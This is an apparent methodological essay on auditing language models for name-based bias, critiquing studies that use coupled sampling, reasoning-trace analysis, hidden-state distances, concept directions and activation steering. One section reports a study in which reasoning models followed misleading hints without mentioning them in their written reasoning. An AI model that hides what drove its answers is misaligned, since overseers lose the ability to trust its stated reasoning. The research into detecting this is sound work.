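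Coupled sampling reduces the variation between samples instead of averaging over it. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its usual probability. If the auditor saves the random numbers from the Emily run and reuses them for the Lakisha run, a token can change only if the different prompt altered the probabilities enough to change which token has the highest total.

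Suppose the model approves Emily with probability 62% and Lakisha with probability 57%, as in the first section, and answers with one letter. With independent sampling, the two decisions differ in 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.38 × 0.57, or 48%, of pairs. With shared noise, they differ in 5% of pairs, always in Emily's favour. Both methods estimate the same five-point gap, but sharing noise reduces the variance of the difference from 0.48 to 0.05 per pair, so it needs about a tenth as many samples for the same precision.

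Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that sharing the noise reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance, so it helps whenever the scores tend to rise and fall together. They compared different models on the same prompt and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with independent noise. The same algebra applies to one model on two prompts.

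Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied coupling to changes of name, sex and race. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who loses her treasure and her crew. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Seemingly irrelevant edits, such as removing the adjective "trusty", also changed the story, so the happy ending can't be attributed to anything the name suggests. Coupling removes the need for a within-prompt baseline, because an unchanged prompt with the same noise reproduces the same trace, but the placebo edit is still needed.

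They also had the model invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, but after the change most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two groups' original medians would have missed this pattern. Without a placebo edit, it is hard to say how strong the evidence is.

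Coupling weakens as traces get longer, because after the first token that differs, the model is continuing two different texts. The noise is also assigned by token position. If "Emily" takes one token in one trace and "Lakisha" takes two in the other, every later word is shifted by one position, so matching words no longer get the same noise.

If the auditor changes only the prompt, setting the same random seed is enough, provided both runs draw random numbers in the same order. If the edit falls inside text that the model has already generated, as with Captain Lyra, resetting the seed would restart the random number generator from the first token's noise, so Chatzi and colleagues saved the generator's state at every step. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead infers suitable noise from a finished text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays the noise after changing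 a target score in the prompt, to produce a better or worse version of a student's writing.

Other ways of sharing random noise between the two prompts would pair the traces differently, but would also leave each prompt's distribution of traces unchanged. The choice does not affect the average gap in approvals, but it can change the share of pairs in which the decision flips. So a claim that a particular trace would have ended in denial "had the applicant been Lakisha" depends on the sampling method as well as the model.

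### Cutting traces short

An auditor can also follow the decision as the reasoning develops by stopping each trace at several points and asking for an answer. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* did this with three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. The models predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years or will default on a credit card payment. Each task had 5,000 counterfactual pairs, which differed in race for the reoffending task and in sex for the other two. Each model answered with and without reasoning, always at temperature 0.

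Of the 41,404 usable pairs, 688 (1.7%) got conflicting answers without reasoning and 3,576 (8.6%) with it. Reasoning created 3,508 conflicts and resolved 620, and it created more than it resolved in all nine combinations of model and task. There were far more opportunities to create conflicts than to resolve them, because 40,716 pairs agreed without reasoning. If 8.6% of pairs conflicted with reasoning regardless of whether they had conflicted without it, reasoning would create about 3,517 conflicts and resolve about 629, close to the observed numbers. The paper presents the imbalance as an asymmetric effect of reasoning, but it adds little to the finding that conflicts became about five times as common.

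The paper argues that sampling noise cannot explain that increase, because the models ran at temperature 0. But it used no placebo edit, and a long trace gives any small change of wording more chances to alter the answer. The direction of the conflicts gives some indication of the cause. In the income task, reasoning created 1,451 conflicts, and the male version got the higher prediction in 754 of them and the female version in 697. This nearly even split looks like general instability. In the reoffending task, QwQ-32B predicted that only the non-White version would reoffend in 269 of the new conflicts and that only the White version would in 82, an imbalance that instability alone would not produce.

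To see how conflicts arose, the study cut each reasoning trace into ten segments and measured the probability of "Yes" after each one. Among pairs where reasoning created a conflict, the average gap between the two versions rose from 0.024 without reasoning to 0.835 at the end. Among pairs where it resolved one, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.022. These changes are partly a result of selection, because the study grouped pairs by whether the two versions agreed at the start and at the end. The intermediate measurements are more informative, and they show the gap in the first group growing as the reasoning progressed.

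Forced answers can also mislead. If the model usually compares the loan with the applicant's income near the end of its reasoning, an answer forced halfway through is a guess that the full trace would have corrected. Two traces that make this comparison at different points would then seem to disagree midway, even though they reach the same decision for the same reason.

### Resampling from a single sentence

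In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning instead of interrupting it. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences. To measure a sentence's importance, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different one, and compared the distributions of final answers.

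The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a replacement is weak evidence of whether the sentence matters. The researchers therefore counted only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by embedding similarity. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts, whereas calculations had ranked highest when the model was forced to answer. The two results are compatible, because a calculation can change the answer the model would give at that moment even if an earlier plan had made the calculation almost inevitable.

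In a bias audit, the method could show whether a difference between traces affects decisions. Suppose the sentence "Her income may be unstable" appears in 30% of Lakisha's traces and 10% of Emily's. If resampling shows that including it lowers the chance of approval from 80% to 40% for both applicants, the sentence accounts for a gap of 0.2 × 0.4, or eight percentage points. If including it leaves approvals unchanged, the difference in frequency would be evidence only about the explanation. The method takes considerable compute, since 200 continuations for each of 144 sentences would mean 28,800 for one trace.

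### Similar traces do not show similar processing

A model could write indistinguishable reasoning for Emily and Lakisha, listing the same incomes and credit scores, and still approve Emily more often. Written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched for keywords related to the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer:

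| Where keywords related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Most references to the hints appeared in the reasoning rather than the final answers, and 11.8% of cases had no reference in either. That figure is a rough estimate of hidden influence, because keyword matching can miss hints mentioned in other words and can count keywords such as "pattern" or "source" that were used for another reason. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. The share of cases without any keyword varied by type of hint and was 2.4% for a professor's opinion and about 38% for a visual pattern.

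A name may be easier to leave out than a hint, because the model can explain a decision about income and debt without mentioning it. Sun and colleagues limit their claims to the visible text and cite evidence that computation that affects the answer can leave no interpretable sign there. An auditor who finds no excess difference between the traces therefore still has to compare the decisions, and the hidden states if the weights are public.

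## Bias audits that measure distances between hidden states

In August 2026, *Fair on the Surface?* introduced FairGap, a benchmark that measures how much changing gender, age or race shifts both a model's hidden states and its recommendations. The paper concludes that a non-negligible share of users get stable recommendations despite substantial internal shifts, and calls this "silent internal bias". Its measurements cannot support that conclusion, mainly because FairGap has no baseline for what counts as a substantial shift.

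### How FairGap scores outputs and hidden states

Each prompt lists up to 20 books, films or games that a user liked, summarises the user's favourite genres, and asks for ten recommendations. One sentence, such as "The user is a woman", states the attribute, and the counterfactual prompt changes only that sentence. Six open-weight models answered both versions, picking the most probable token at each step.

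The output score compares the two ranked lists using rank-biased overlap. For each depth d from 1 to 10, let A_d be the share of titles that the top d entries of the two lists have in common. Then

output score = 1 − (Σ 0.9^(d−1) A_d) / (Σ 0.9^(d−1)),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no title in common. The formula in the paper multiplies the first sum by 0.1 instead of dividing it by the second, which would give identical lists a score of 0.35. The reported averages go as low as 0.07, so the code presumably normalises the sum. The top of the list matters most. Replacing only the first title gives a score of 0.36, while replacing only the tenth gives 0.006.

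The internal score is a weighted average of the cosine distances between the two prompts' hidden states at the last token, measured after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the layers. To set the weights, the researchers trained a linear probe at each depth to tell the groups apart and measured its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other. Each weight is proportional to the AUC minus 0.5, so a depth where the probe does no better than chance has zero weight.

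The weighting seems to make little difference. For Mistral-7B recommending films, the four distances after a change of race were 0.0001, 0.008, 0.062 and 0.211. Their unweighted average is 0.070, the same as the published score. The probes can probably separate the groups about equally well at every depth, because the prompt states the attribute outright. With equal weights, the last layer accounts for 75% of this score and 95% of the corresponding score for Qwen-7B.

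Average internal scores ranged from about 0.001 to 0.070 in most tests, and average output scores from 0.40 to 0.98. The paper also reports the rank correlation between the two scores across users, which averaged between 0.040 and 0.224 over the six models, depending on the attribute and the type of item. For individual models, it ranged from −0.154 to 0.379.

### No control for irrelevant edits

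The paper treats the attribute as the cause of both kinds of shift, but neither the main text nor the appendices include a random-pair baseline, a paraphrase or a repeated run. The appendices vary the token position, the prompt template, the thresholds and the weight given to lower ranks. These checks show how the scores depend on the method, but not how much an irrelevant edit would have changed them.

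For example, changing the race gave Mistral-7B an average output score of 0.983 for films, so the two lists had almost nothing in common. That would be alarming if harmless rewording left the list intact, but the paper doesn't test this. Even without sampling noise, a small edit can swap two titles that are nearly tied for first place, which can then change the rest of the list.

In one appendix, the researchers come close to running a placebo test. They describe the users' ages in four ways and measure the difference between younger and older users of a Llama model each time. With "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", the internal score was 0.009 and the output score was 0.620. With "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old", the scores fell to 0.004 and 0.469, although the age gap was the same. The researchers could have used the prompts they already had to get a placebo baseline, by comparing "in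 their 20s" with "a 25-year-old" for the same user.

Without a random-pair baseline, the internal scores also cannot be used to rank models. *Fair on the Surface?* reports a markedly lower internal score for Qwen-32B than for Qwen-7B, with a gap of about 17-fold for race and films (0.002 against 0.035). But anisotropy can create gaps of this size, as in the earlier rescaling example.

The uncorrected ranking looks odd for Gemma-7B. When the gender changed, its four distances for films averaged about 0.00001, compared with 0.016 for Mistral-7B. Yet Gemma's recommendations changed more, with an output score of 0.723 against 0.467. Gemma's hidden states may lie very close together in general. The researchers could check this without running the models again by measuring the distances between the hidden states for different users' prompts.

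### Why a weak correlation does not reveal hidden bias

*Fair on the Surface?* takes the low correlations as evidence that internal and output shifts are decoupled. However, noise in either score would also lower the correlation. Treat each score as a signal plus noise, where noise means differences between users that have nothing to do with the attribute's effect, such as two titles being nearly tied. If the noise in one score is independent of everything else, it leaves the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increases their variances. Therefore

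observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_in × R_out),

where R_in and R_out are the reliabilities of the internal and output scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that comes from the signal. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.23, close to FairGap's highest average. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only a guide for rank correlations.

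An auditor can estimate reliability by scoring the same users with two wordings of the same contrast and correlating the two sets of scores. The age test produced the data needed for this, but the paper reports only the averages.

Noise that affects both scores has the opposite effect. A quirk of wording that changes both the hidden state and the list creates a correlation that the attribute didn't cause. So the true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.224.

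The design lowers the correlation in two other ways. First, when nearly every list changes completely, as for Mistral-7B and race, the output scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Second, the hidden state at the last prompt token directly produces only the first token of the first title, while the output score covers all ten titles, so a small internal shift can go with a completely different list. A near-tie for the first title would explain such cases just as well as the "shallow surface cues" the paper suggests.

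### What the four quadrants can show

FairGap sorts users into four quadrants by whether their internal and output scores are high or low. The silent internal bias quadrant, where the internal score is high and the output score is low, contained 20% of users for Llama-8B with gender and films, 33% for Qwen-7B with race and books, and 19% for Mistral-7B with age and games.

Some users will fall into this quadrant almost however the scores are related. If both scores follow a normal distribution with correlation r, and the thresholds are the medians, the quadrant's expected share is

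1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π.

With median thresholds, the quadrant for silent internal bias would hold 25% of users if the two scores were unrelated, and still 7% if their correlation (r) were 0.9. As a robustness check, the paper applied median thresholds to Llama-8B with gender and films, and the quadrant held 23.4% of users. With thresholds at the 75th percentile, it held 18.4%, compared with the 18.75% expected for unrelated scores. Silent internal bias was therefore about as common as it would be if the scores were unrelated.

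For its main results, the paper fits the thresholds to the data with a method called Joint Otsu. The method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that puts the centres of the four quadrants farthest from the overall centre, weighting each quadrant by its number of users. It rejects any pair that leaves a quadrant empty, so every quadrant is guaranteed to contain users.

The method also adds the squared differences in output score and internal score, apparently without putting the two scores on a common scale. Two of the paper's example users have output scores of 1.000 and 0.113, and internal scores of 0.001 and 0.019. The difference in their output scores contributes about 2,400 times as much to the squared distance between them as the difference in their internal scores. The threshold for a "high" internal score may therefore depend mostly on accidental patterns in the output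 scores.

Even with a better method, fitted thresholds could only show that a shift is large compared with other users' shifts in the same test. Dividing every internal score by 1,000, for example, would leave a median split unchanged. In the test with race and books, 90% of Mistral-7B's users counted as having high scores on both axes, although the model's average internal score was 0.001, compared with 0.070 for films.

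FairGap identifies users whose hidden states moved unusually far while their recommendations stayed stable, which an output test cannot do. An auditor could test whether these users are at greater risk by checking whether a new prompt template changes their recommendations more often than those of users who scored low on both measures. The researchers ran three templates on Llama-8B but did not report this comparison.

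### Removing the gender direction

*Fair on the Surface?* also tested whether a smaller internal score leads to more similar recommendations. The researchers averaged the hidden states for women and for men at each layer, and took the direction v of the difference between the two averages. At the five layers where the averages were furthest apart, they replaced each hidden state h with h − (h·v)v while the model read the prompt, which removes everything along that direction. The paper says this cut the internal score by 3 to 8 times. It measured three cases:

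| Model and items | Internal score | Reduction | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 to 0.00194 | 1.7 times | 0.381 to 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 to 0.00092 | 7.4 times | 0.400 to 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 to 0.00014 | 7.9 times | 0.359 to 0.764 |

The recommendations for women and men became less alike in all three cases. The paper's summary table lists three more cases, two for Mistral-7B and one for a Gemma model, but marks them as estimates that assume a 7.8-fold reduction, so they are not evidence that the effect extends to other models or attributes.

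According to the same table, rewriting the system prompt lowers the output score and is preferable to removing the direction. Its estimates are based on an assumed reduction of 5%. The three rows marked as measured also show a reduction of 5%, to the precision given, so those figures may be estimates too.

The starting value of 0.00683 for Qwen2.5-7B and films is also doubtful. The appendix lists the distances at the four depths for this case, and the largest is 0.00198. The score is a weighted average of these distances and cannot exceed the largest, so at least one of the figures is wrong. If the four distances are correct, the starting score was at most 0.00198, and the reduction was closer to 2-fold than 7-fold.

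The internal score falls partly because of how the method works. The direction v is the mean difference vector scaled to length 1, so removing it makes the average difference between women and men at that layer zero, apart from sampling error. The internal score measures differences between the same two groups of prompts, so it should fall unless later layers restore the difference. The size of the fall suggests that most of the distance in Qwen3-32B was a shift common to all users, while in Qwen2.5-7B with books more of it varied from user to user.

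The method does not guarantee that output differences will grow, but the growth may have a cause unrelated to gender. Suppose the hidden states for women average 52 along v and those for men average 48. The method sets both to 0, which removes the 4-unit difference but also about 50 units that the two groups share. If the model's recommendations depend on that shared part, removing it may make them less stable for everyone. Setting both to 50 would remove the difference and keep the shared part, and removing an unrelated direction would show how much instability the procedure itself causes. The paper reports neither control, nor whether the recommendations still matched users' tastes after the removal.

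### Associations measured against a reference model

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, compare a model before and after further training to test whether it has come to associate a social group with more negative sentences. They treat strong agreement between their internal measure and the model's outputs as evidence that the measure works, whereas FairGap treats weak agreement as a sign of hidden bias.

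One audit describes each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. This list is called a relative representation, and it can be compared across models even if training has rotated the hidden states. For each group, the audit takes 50 neutral sentences, such as "[group] go to the park", and measures their average Euclidean distance to 100 positive sentences and to 100 negative ones. The association score B is the distance to the negative sentences minus the distance to the positive ones. If a group is 0.30 from the negative sentences and 0.25 from the positive ones, B is 0.05. If further training changes these distances to 0.22 and 0.28, B becomes −0.06. The bias shift ΔB is then −0.11, which means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

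To create models with different amounts of bias, the researchers trained one copy of each model on harmless examples and another on partly harmful ones. They then averaged the two copies' weights in five proportions, for a total of seven versions. They did this for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using both full training and LoRA, which uses less compute by training only small added matrices. ΔB correlated significantly with the change on output benchmarks in 15 of 18 settings. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes. Two of the three settings without a significant correlation used Gemma with LoRA. The internal audit took about 3 minutes per model, while the output benchmarks took 9 to 156 minutes.

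Jeliński and colleagues pool the results for all groups and all seven versions, but five of the versions are mixtures of the other two, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Any measure that changes steadily from the harmless version to the harmful one will correlate with harm, whether or not it concerns a particular group. On Llama, 1 − CKA, which ignores the direction of a change, correlated with the harmfulness benchmark almost as strongly as ΔB did (0.67 against 0.68 in absolute value). ΔB had a clearly stronger correlation with the stereotype test (0.84 against 0.54), which suggests that the direction adds information there. Correlating ΔB with output bias across groups within a single version would be a stronger test.

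The paper's explanation for the method's success is also incomplete. It argues that relative representations help because training changes the geometry of the hidden states. But SEAT, the older association test used for comparison, computes cosines separately within each model, so a rotation does not affect it either. ΔB still did better than SEAT on Llama at detecting increased bias on the harmfulness benchmark, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.78, although another table gives ΔB's AUC as 0.89 for what appears to be the same test.

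This method can screen a new version of a model for changes in bias toward groups that no output benchmark covers. It might also reveal a shift before the model's answers change, but the experiments do not test that, because they validate ΔB only against changes that the output benchmarks also detected. The method cannot detect a bias that the reference model already had and that training left unchanged.

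### High CKA after instruction tuning

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compares 30 models using six scores, five based on the models' answers and one on their hidden states. The hidden-state score is the CKA between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The paper reports this score for only five pairs.

After tuning, Gemma 2 9B switched from naming a man or a woman to answering "unknown" on 2,074 of 2,836 ambiguous questions about gender, where "unknown" is the fair answer. But CKA between matching layers of the two versions was still 0.94 on gender questions, and the averages for the five pairs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning suppresses stereotypical associations instead of removing them.

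CKA cannot establish this, because a constant shift does not change it, and a general tendency to answer "unknown" could be such a shift. The scores are also high for layers that do not match. For Gemma 2 9B, the average CKA over all combinations of layers was 0.91, only 0.03 below the score for matching layers. The scores may also depend mostly on the questions' topics and templates. Even a perfect score would not show that a stereotype remained.

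The evidence from answers is more convincing. When another set of questions offered two people and no "unknown" option, stereotypical preferences reappeared in several tuned models, especially small ones. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" when it could, but favoured women when it had to choose. Questions in a different format therefore revealed biases that the first test had missed, and this required no access to the hidden states. CKA adds a check on whether tuning has rearranged the model's representations of these questions, which an auditor cannot learn from answers.

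### Directions for concepts

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, avoid counterfactual prompts altogether. Their method, BiasLens, tests whether a model's internal direction for "doctor" is closer to its direction for "male" or for "female":

1. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about the concept. A linear classifier at each layer learns to distinguish them from 150 random web sentences, which gives a direction for the concept.
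2. The researchers run one neutral prompt through the model and push its hidden state along that direction at every layer, until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of mostly inactive features, processes the last layer's state with and without the push. The difference between the two normalised lists is the concept's vector.
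4. The bias score is |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|.

The BiasLens abstract reports correlations above 0.85 with established bias measures, but only 4 of the 18 correlations in the results are that high. The comparisons with output measures cover only six concepts, including food, price and music, and look at whether the model links them to positive or negative sentiment. With six concepts, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. On Llama 3.1 8B, BiasLens had a correlation of 1.00 with one output measure of fairness and −0.94 with another. The two measures also had a correlation of −0.94 with each other, so no internal score could have agreed with both.

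For gender, Gao and colleagues scored 40 occupations and compared the results with SEAT. They kept only occupations with a significant SEAT result, but the published p-values come from a one-sided test that detects only associations with men. In Gemma 2 2B, this left 15 occupations and excluded "receptionist" and "housekeeper", which had the strongest gender associations. The correlation of 0.79 for that model therefore gives no information about occupations the model associates with women.

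BiasLens has also not been shown to give unbiased concepts a score of zero. Every occupation scored between 0.15 and 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.10 and 0.17 in Gemma 2 9B. If the "female" vector were noisier than the "male" one, it would have a lower cosine similarity with most concepts, and nearly every concept would look biased. The score ignores the sign of the difference, so it would not show that most differences were in the same direction. Scoring concepts with no plausible link to gender would reveal the problem.

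In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 40 occupations scores 0, 0.0039 or 0.0078. These are multiples of 1/256, the gap between neighbouring values from 0.5 to 1 in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. Rounding may therefore have erased most of the differences. The models also received different neutral prompts, such as "Identified as" and "Commonly seen as", so their scores are not directly comparable.

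BiasLens can examine associations for which nobody has built a test. In Gemma 2 2B, "surgery" aligned differently with public and private insurance, with a score of 0.113, the highest of the five contrasts tested for surgery. In Gemma 2 9B, the score for the same contrast was 0.003. The abstract presents the smaller model's result as evidence that insurance status can bias a model's diagnoses, but the experiment measured only how concepts align. To show a bias in medical advice, an auditor would have to change the insurance status in otherwise identical patient cases and compare the model's recommendations.

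## Bias audits that change hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model's decision depends on a difference between hidden states by changing a hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. The distance between the states doesn't show this. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state or removes one. For example, FairGap removes the gender direction. Activation patching replaces the hidden state with one saved from a run on another prompt.

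### Encoded information and used information

Suppose the approval margin is 0.5 for Emily and 0.3 for Lakisha. The auditor saves the hidden state at one layer and token position in the Lakisha run, then substitutes it for the corresponding state in the Emily run. If Emily's margin falls to 0.45, about a quarter of the gap passes through that state. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the name affects the decision.

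These experiments can support three different claims. A model encodes race if its hidden states differ systematically between the two groups of names. It can be made to act on race if some change to its hidden states along that difference alters its decisions. It acts on race in ordinary use if the differences that real names produce are large enough to alter its decisions.

A probe can separate two groups, and adding a multiple of the difference between their hidden states can change a model's decisions, even if changing the name never does. For example, a model might have a hidden state with two coordinates and approve whenever the first is positive, unless the second exceeds 20. Suppose changing Emily to Lakisha raises only the second coordinate, from 0 to 1. A probe could then tell the groups apart perfectly, and adding 40 times the difference would turn every approval into a denial,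 but changing the name would not alter any decision.

Patching avoids such exaggerated changes because the model itself produced the substituted state, although it may never produce that state together with the others in the Emily run. Patching can also reveal effects that cancel. If the name lowers the margin by 0.2 through one part of the network and raises it by 0.2 through another, an output test shows no difference, but patching each part separately would reveal both effects.

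### The mortgage study

Tripathy and Buckmann found output parity in their mortgage audit. Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27% of the 1,500 applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of the same applications with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 of them and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10 (p = 0.83). These counts imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for the gap in approval rates. The approval margins did not differ significantly either.

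The cosine similarity between the hidden states of paired prompts was close to 1 at all layers, with a slight dip at the last. The length of the mean difference vector grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they took 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. At every second layer, they added or subtracted a multiple of that layer's mean difference vector μ, from 5μ to 40μ, at the last token's hidden state. Adding μ moves the hidden state towards those of applications with Black-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40μ turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Steering had little effect in early or late layers, or for the other combinations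 of group, initial decision and direction.

Tripathy and Buckmann then took the mean difference vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals when scaled to only 10 times its original length. They infer that the growing difference in late layers is a racial signal relevant to the decision rather than accumulated noise.

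As a placebo test, they repeated the measurements with pairs of names from the same racial group. The mean difference vectors were much shorter, even relative to the length of the hidden states, and flipped far fewer approvals.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also treated the two groups alike in their decisions, and their mean difference vectors grew with depth too. In Qwen, however, the later layers were sensitive, and steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama, steering didn't reliably flip decisions. Steering at the sensitive layers lowered the combined probability of the two permitted answers, A and B, to below 50%, which suggests that the output had become incoherent.

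Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma amplifies information about race from layer to layer, learns not to use it in the late layers, and then suppresses it in the last layer as a "fail-safe".

### Growth and the final drop

The last token is the same in both prompts, so the difference between its hidden states must start at zero and grow as information about the name reaches it. After that, the difference can grow simply because hidden states get longer with depth. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe hidden states lengthening by orders of magnitude, while *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

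General growth in the size of the hidden states seems to explain much of the later rise in the mortgage study. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the mean difference vector was about 1% of the size of individual hidden states both at layer 24, where they say the divergence begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The racial difference therefore grew roughly in proportion to the hidden states between those layers. It may have grown somewhat faster, since a rise from 0.7% to 1.3% would also round to 1% at both layers. The same-race placebo still supports a consistent difference between the two groups of names, but it doesn't show that the model amplifies this difference more than other information.

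An even simpler explanation for the final drop is that the last hidden state may have been rescaled before it was recorded, unlike the earlier ones. A model like Gemma rescales its last hidden state to a standard size before converting it into scores for the next token. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for the software library that Tripathy and Buckmann used, warns that some models normalise the last hidden state they return. A community-made copy of the library's Gemma 3 code on Hugging Face stores the state before each layer, but stores the last state only after the final normalisation.

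Normalisation could easily produce a drop of this size. If a difference of 1,200 is 1% of the hidden state's length, the state is about 120,000 long. Gemma's final normalisation first scales the state so that its coordinates have a mean square of 1. With about 4,000 coordinates, this reduces the state's length to about 63 and the racial difference to about 0.6. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which could raise the difference to 8.

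The dip in cosine similarity also suggests that the last layer did not selectively remove the difference between the two names, since removing it should have made the hidden states more similar in direction. This evidence is not conclusive, because the cosine also reflects differences that vary from pair to pair.

The mortgage study doesn't report whether its last recorded state was normalised, so the cause of the drop remains unconfirmed. Recording the last layer's output before normalisation would show whether normalisation caused it. Another check is to compute the mean difference between high-income and low-income applications. If that difference also dropped in the final layer, the drop would not be a safeguard against racial bias.

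### Vectors of unequal length

Differences in vector length may also distort the comparison between layers. Tripathy and Buckmann describe multiplying each mean difference vector by the same set of factors, but do not mention first scaling the vectors to equal length. If hidden states are four times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, and the racial difference is 1% of their length at both, then 10 times the layer 46 vector is exactly as long as 40 times the layer 24 vector. At those settings, the layer 46 vector flipped every approval and the layer 24 vector flipped nearly all. The layer 46 vector may therefore have been more effective only because it was longer.

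The same-race placebo has this weakness too. Its mean difference vectors were shorter, so multiplying them by 40 changed the hidden states less. Their weaker effect on decisions could reflect their length, their direction or both. Rescaling the same-race vectors to the length of the between-race vector would separate the effect of direction from that of length.

Using vectors of equal length is not enough for a fair comparison. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that hidden-state lengths varied more between prompts in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models, so adding the same vector changes some prompts' hidden states proportionally more than others. It also found that two steering methods could both preserve the hidden state's length but turn it by different angles, and that preserving length did not by itself keep the output stable.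 An auditor should therefore report both the length of each vector and how far it turns the hidden state.

A further control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. At layer 24, the mean difference vector multiplied by 40 is about 40% as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, adding the multiplied vector turns the hidden state by about 22 degrees. A change that large might alter many decisions whatever the vector represents. The mortgage study doesn't report this control in its main text or appendices.

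Subtracting the mean difference vector partly controls for the size of the change to the hidden states, because it makes an equally large change in the opposite direction. Tripathy and Buckmann say in their introduction that steering was markedly less effective when both the group and the direction were reversed, so the size of the change alone probably does not explain the flips. But a random vector could also lower the approval margin when added and raise it when subtracted, so the auditor needs to test many random vectors to find out how often one has an effect as strong as the racial vector's.

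Random vectors may also be too weak a control, since hidden states vary mostly along a few directions and the model may barely respond to changes along others. A stronger control would take difference vectors from edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the loan request, and scale them to the same length.

### Asymmetry can come from the approval threshold

Tripathy and Buckmann pushed White approvals towards Black-associated names and Black approvals towards White-associated names. They expected similar flip rates in both directions if the model treated race symmetrically. The rates differed, which they interpret as a directional bias, and they suggest that training produced non-linear associations between race and creditworthiness.

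A simpler model produces the same pattern. Suppose every approved application has a margin of 1 and every denied one a margin of −4. Adding 40μ lowers any margin by 3, and subtracting it raises any margin by 3:

| Application | Steered towards | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | 1 | −2 | Flips |
| Black name, approved | White names | 1 | 4 | Unchanged |
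| White name, denied | Black names | −4 | −7 | Unchanged |
| Black name, denied | White names | −4 | −1 | Unchanged |

Steering has the same strength in every row, but only approvals for White-associated names flip. Comparing changes in the margin instead of flip rates would show whether the effect is really asymmetric.

A linear effect could still be a concern, because in this example steering from White-associated toward Black-associated names lowers the chance of approval. But the difference that names actually produce is only a fortieth as large as the steering vector, so it would lower the margin by 0.075, reducing a 50% chance of approval to 48%. With an effect that small, approval rates could be nearly equal even if the model had no mechanism to suppress it.

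### Does the model ignore race in its late layers?

Another possible explanation for the weak effect of steering in late layers is that the model has already finished weighing the application and is converting its decision into an answer. New information about the applicant, including income or credit score, might then have no effect in those layers. An auditor could test this by taking the difference between the hidden states for high and low credit scores at layer 24 and adding it at layer 46. If that also failed to change decisions, the insensitivity would not be specific to race.

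Demonstrating suppression would require finding the part of the network that counteracts the racial signal, disabling it, and showing that ordinary applications then receive unequal decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they have not fully characterised the mechanism and don't know how much of it comes from instruction tuning.

The difference vector may also represent more than race. The two groups of names may differ systematically in frequency or token count, and the same-race pairs used as a placebo could average out those differences along with many quirks of individual names. A better placebo would pair names of the same race so that the first is always more common, or always has fewer tokens.

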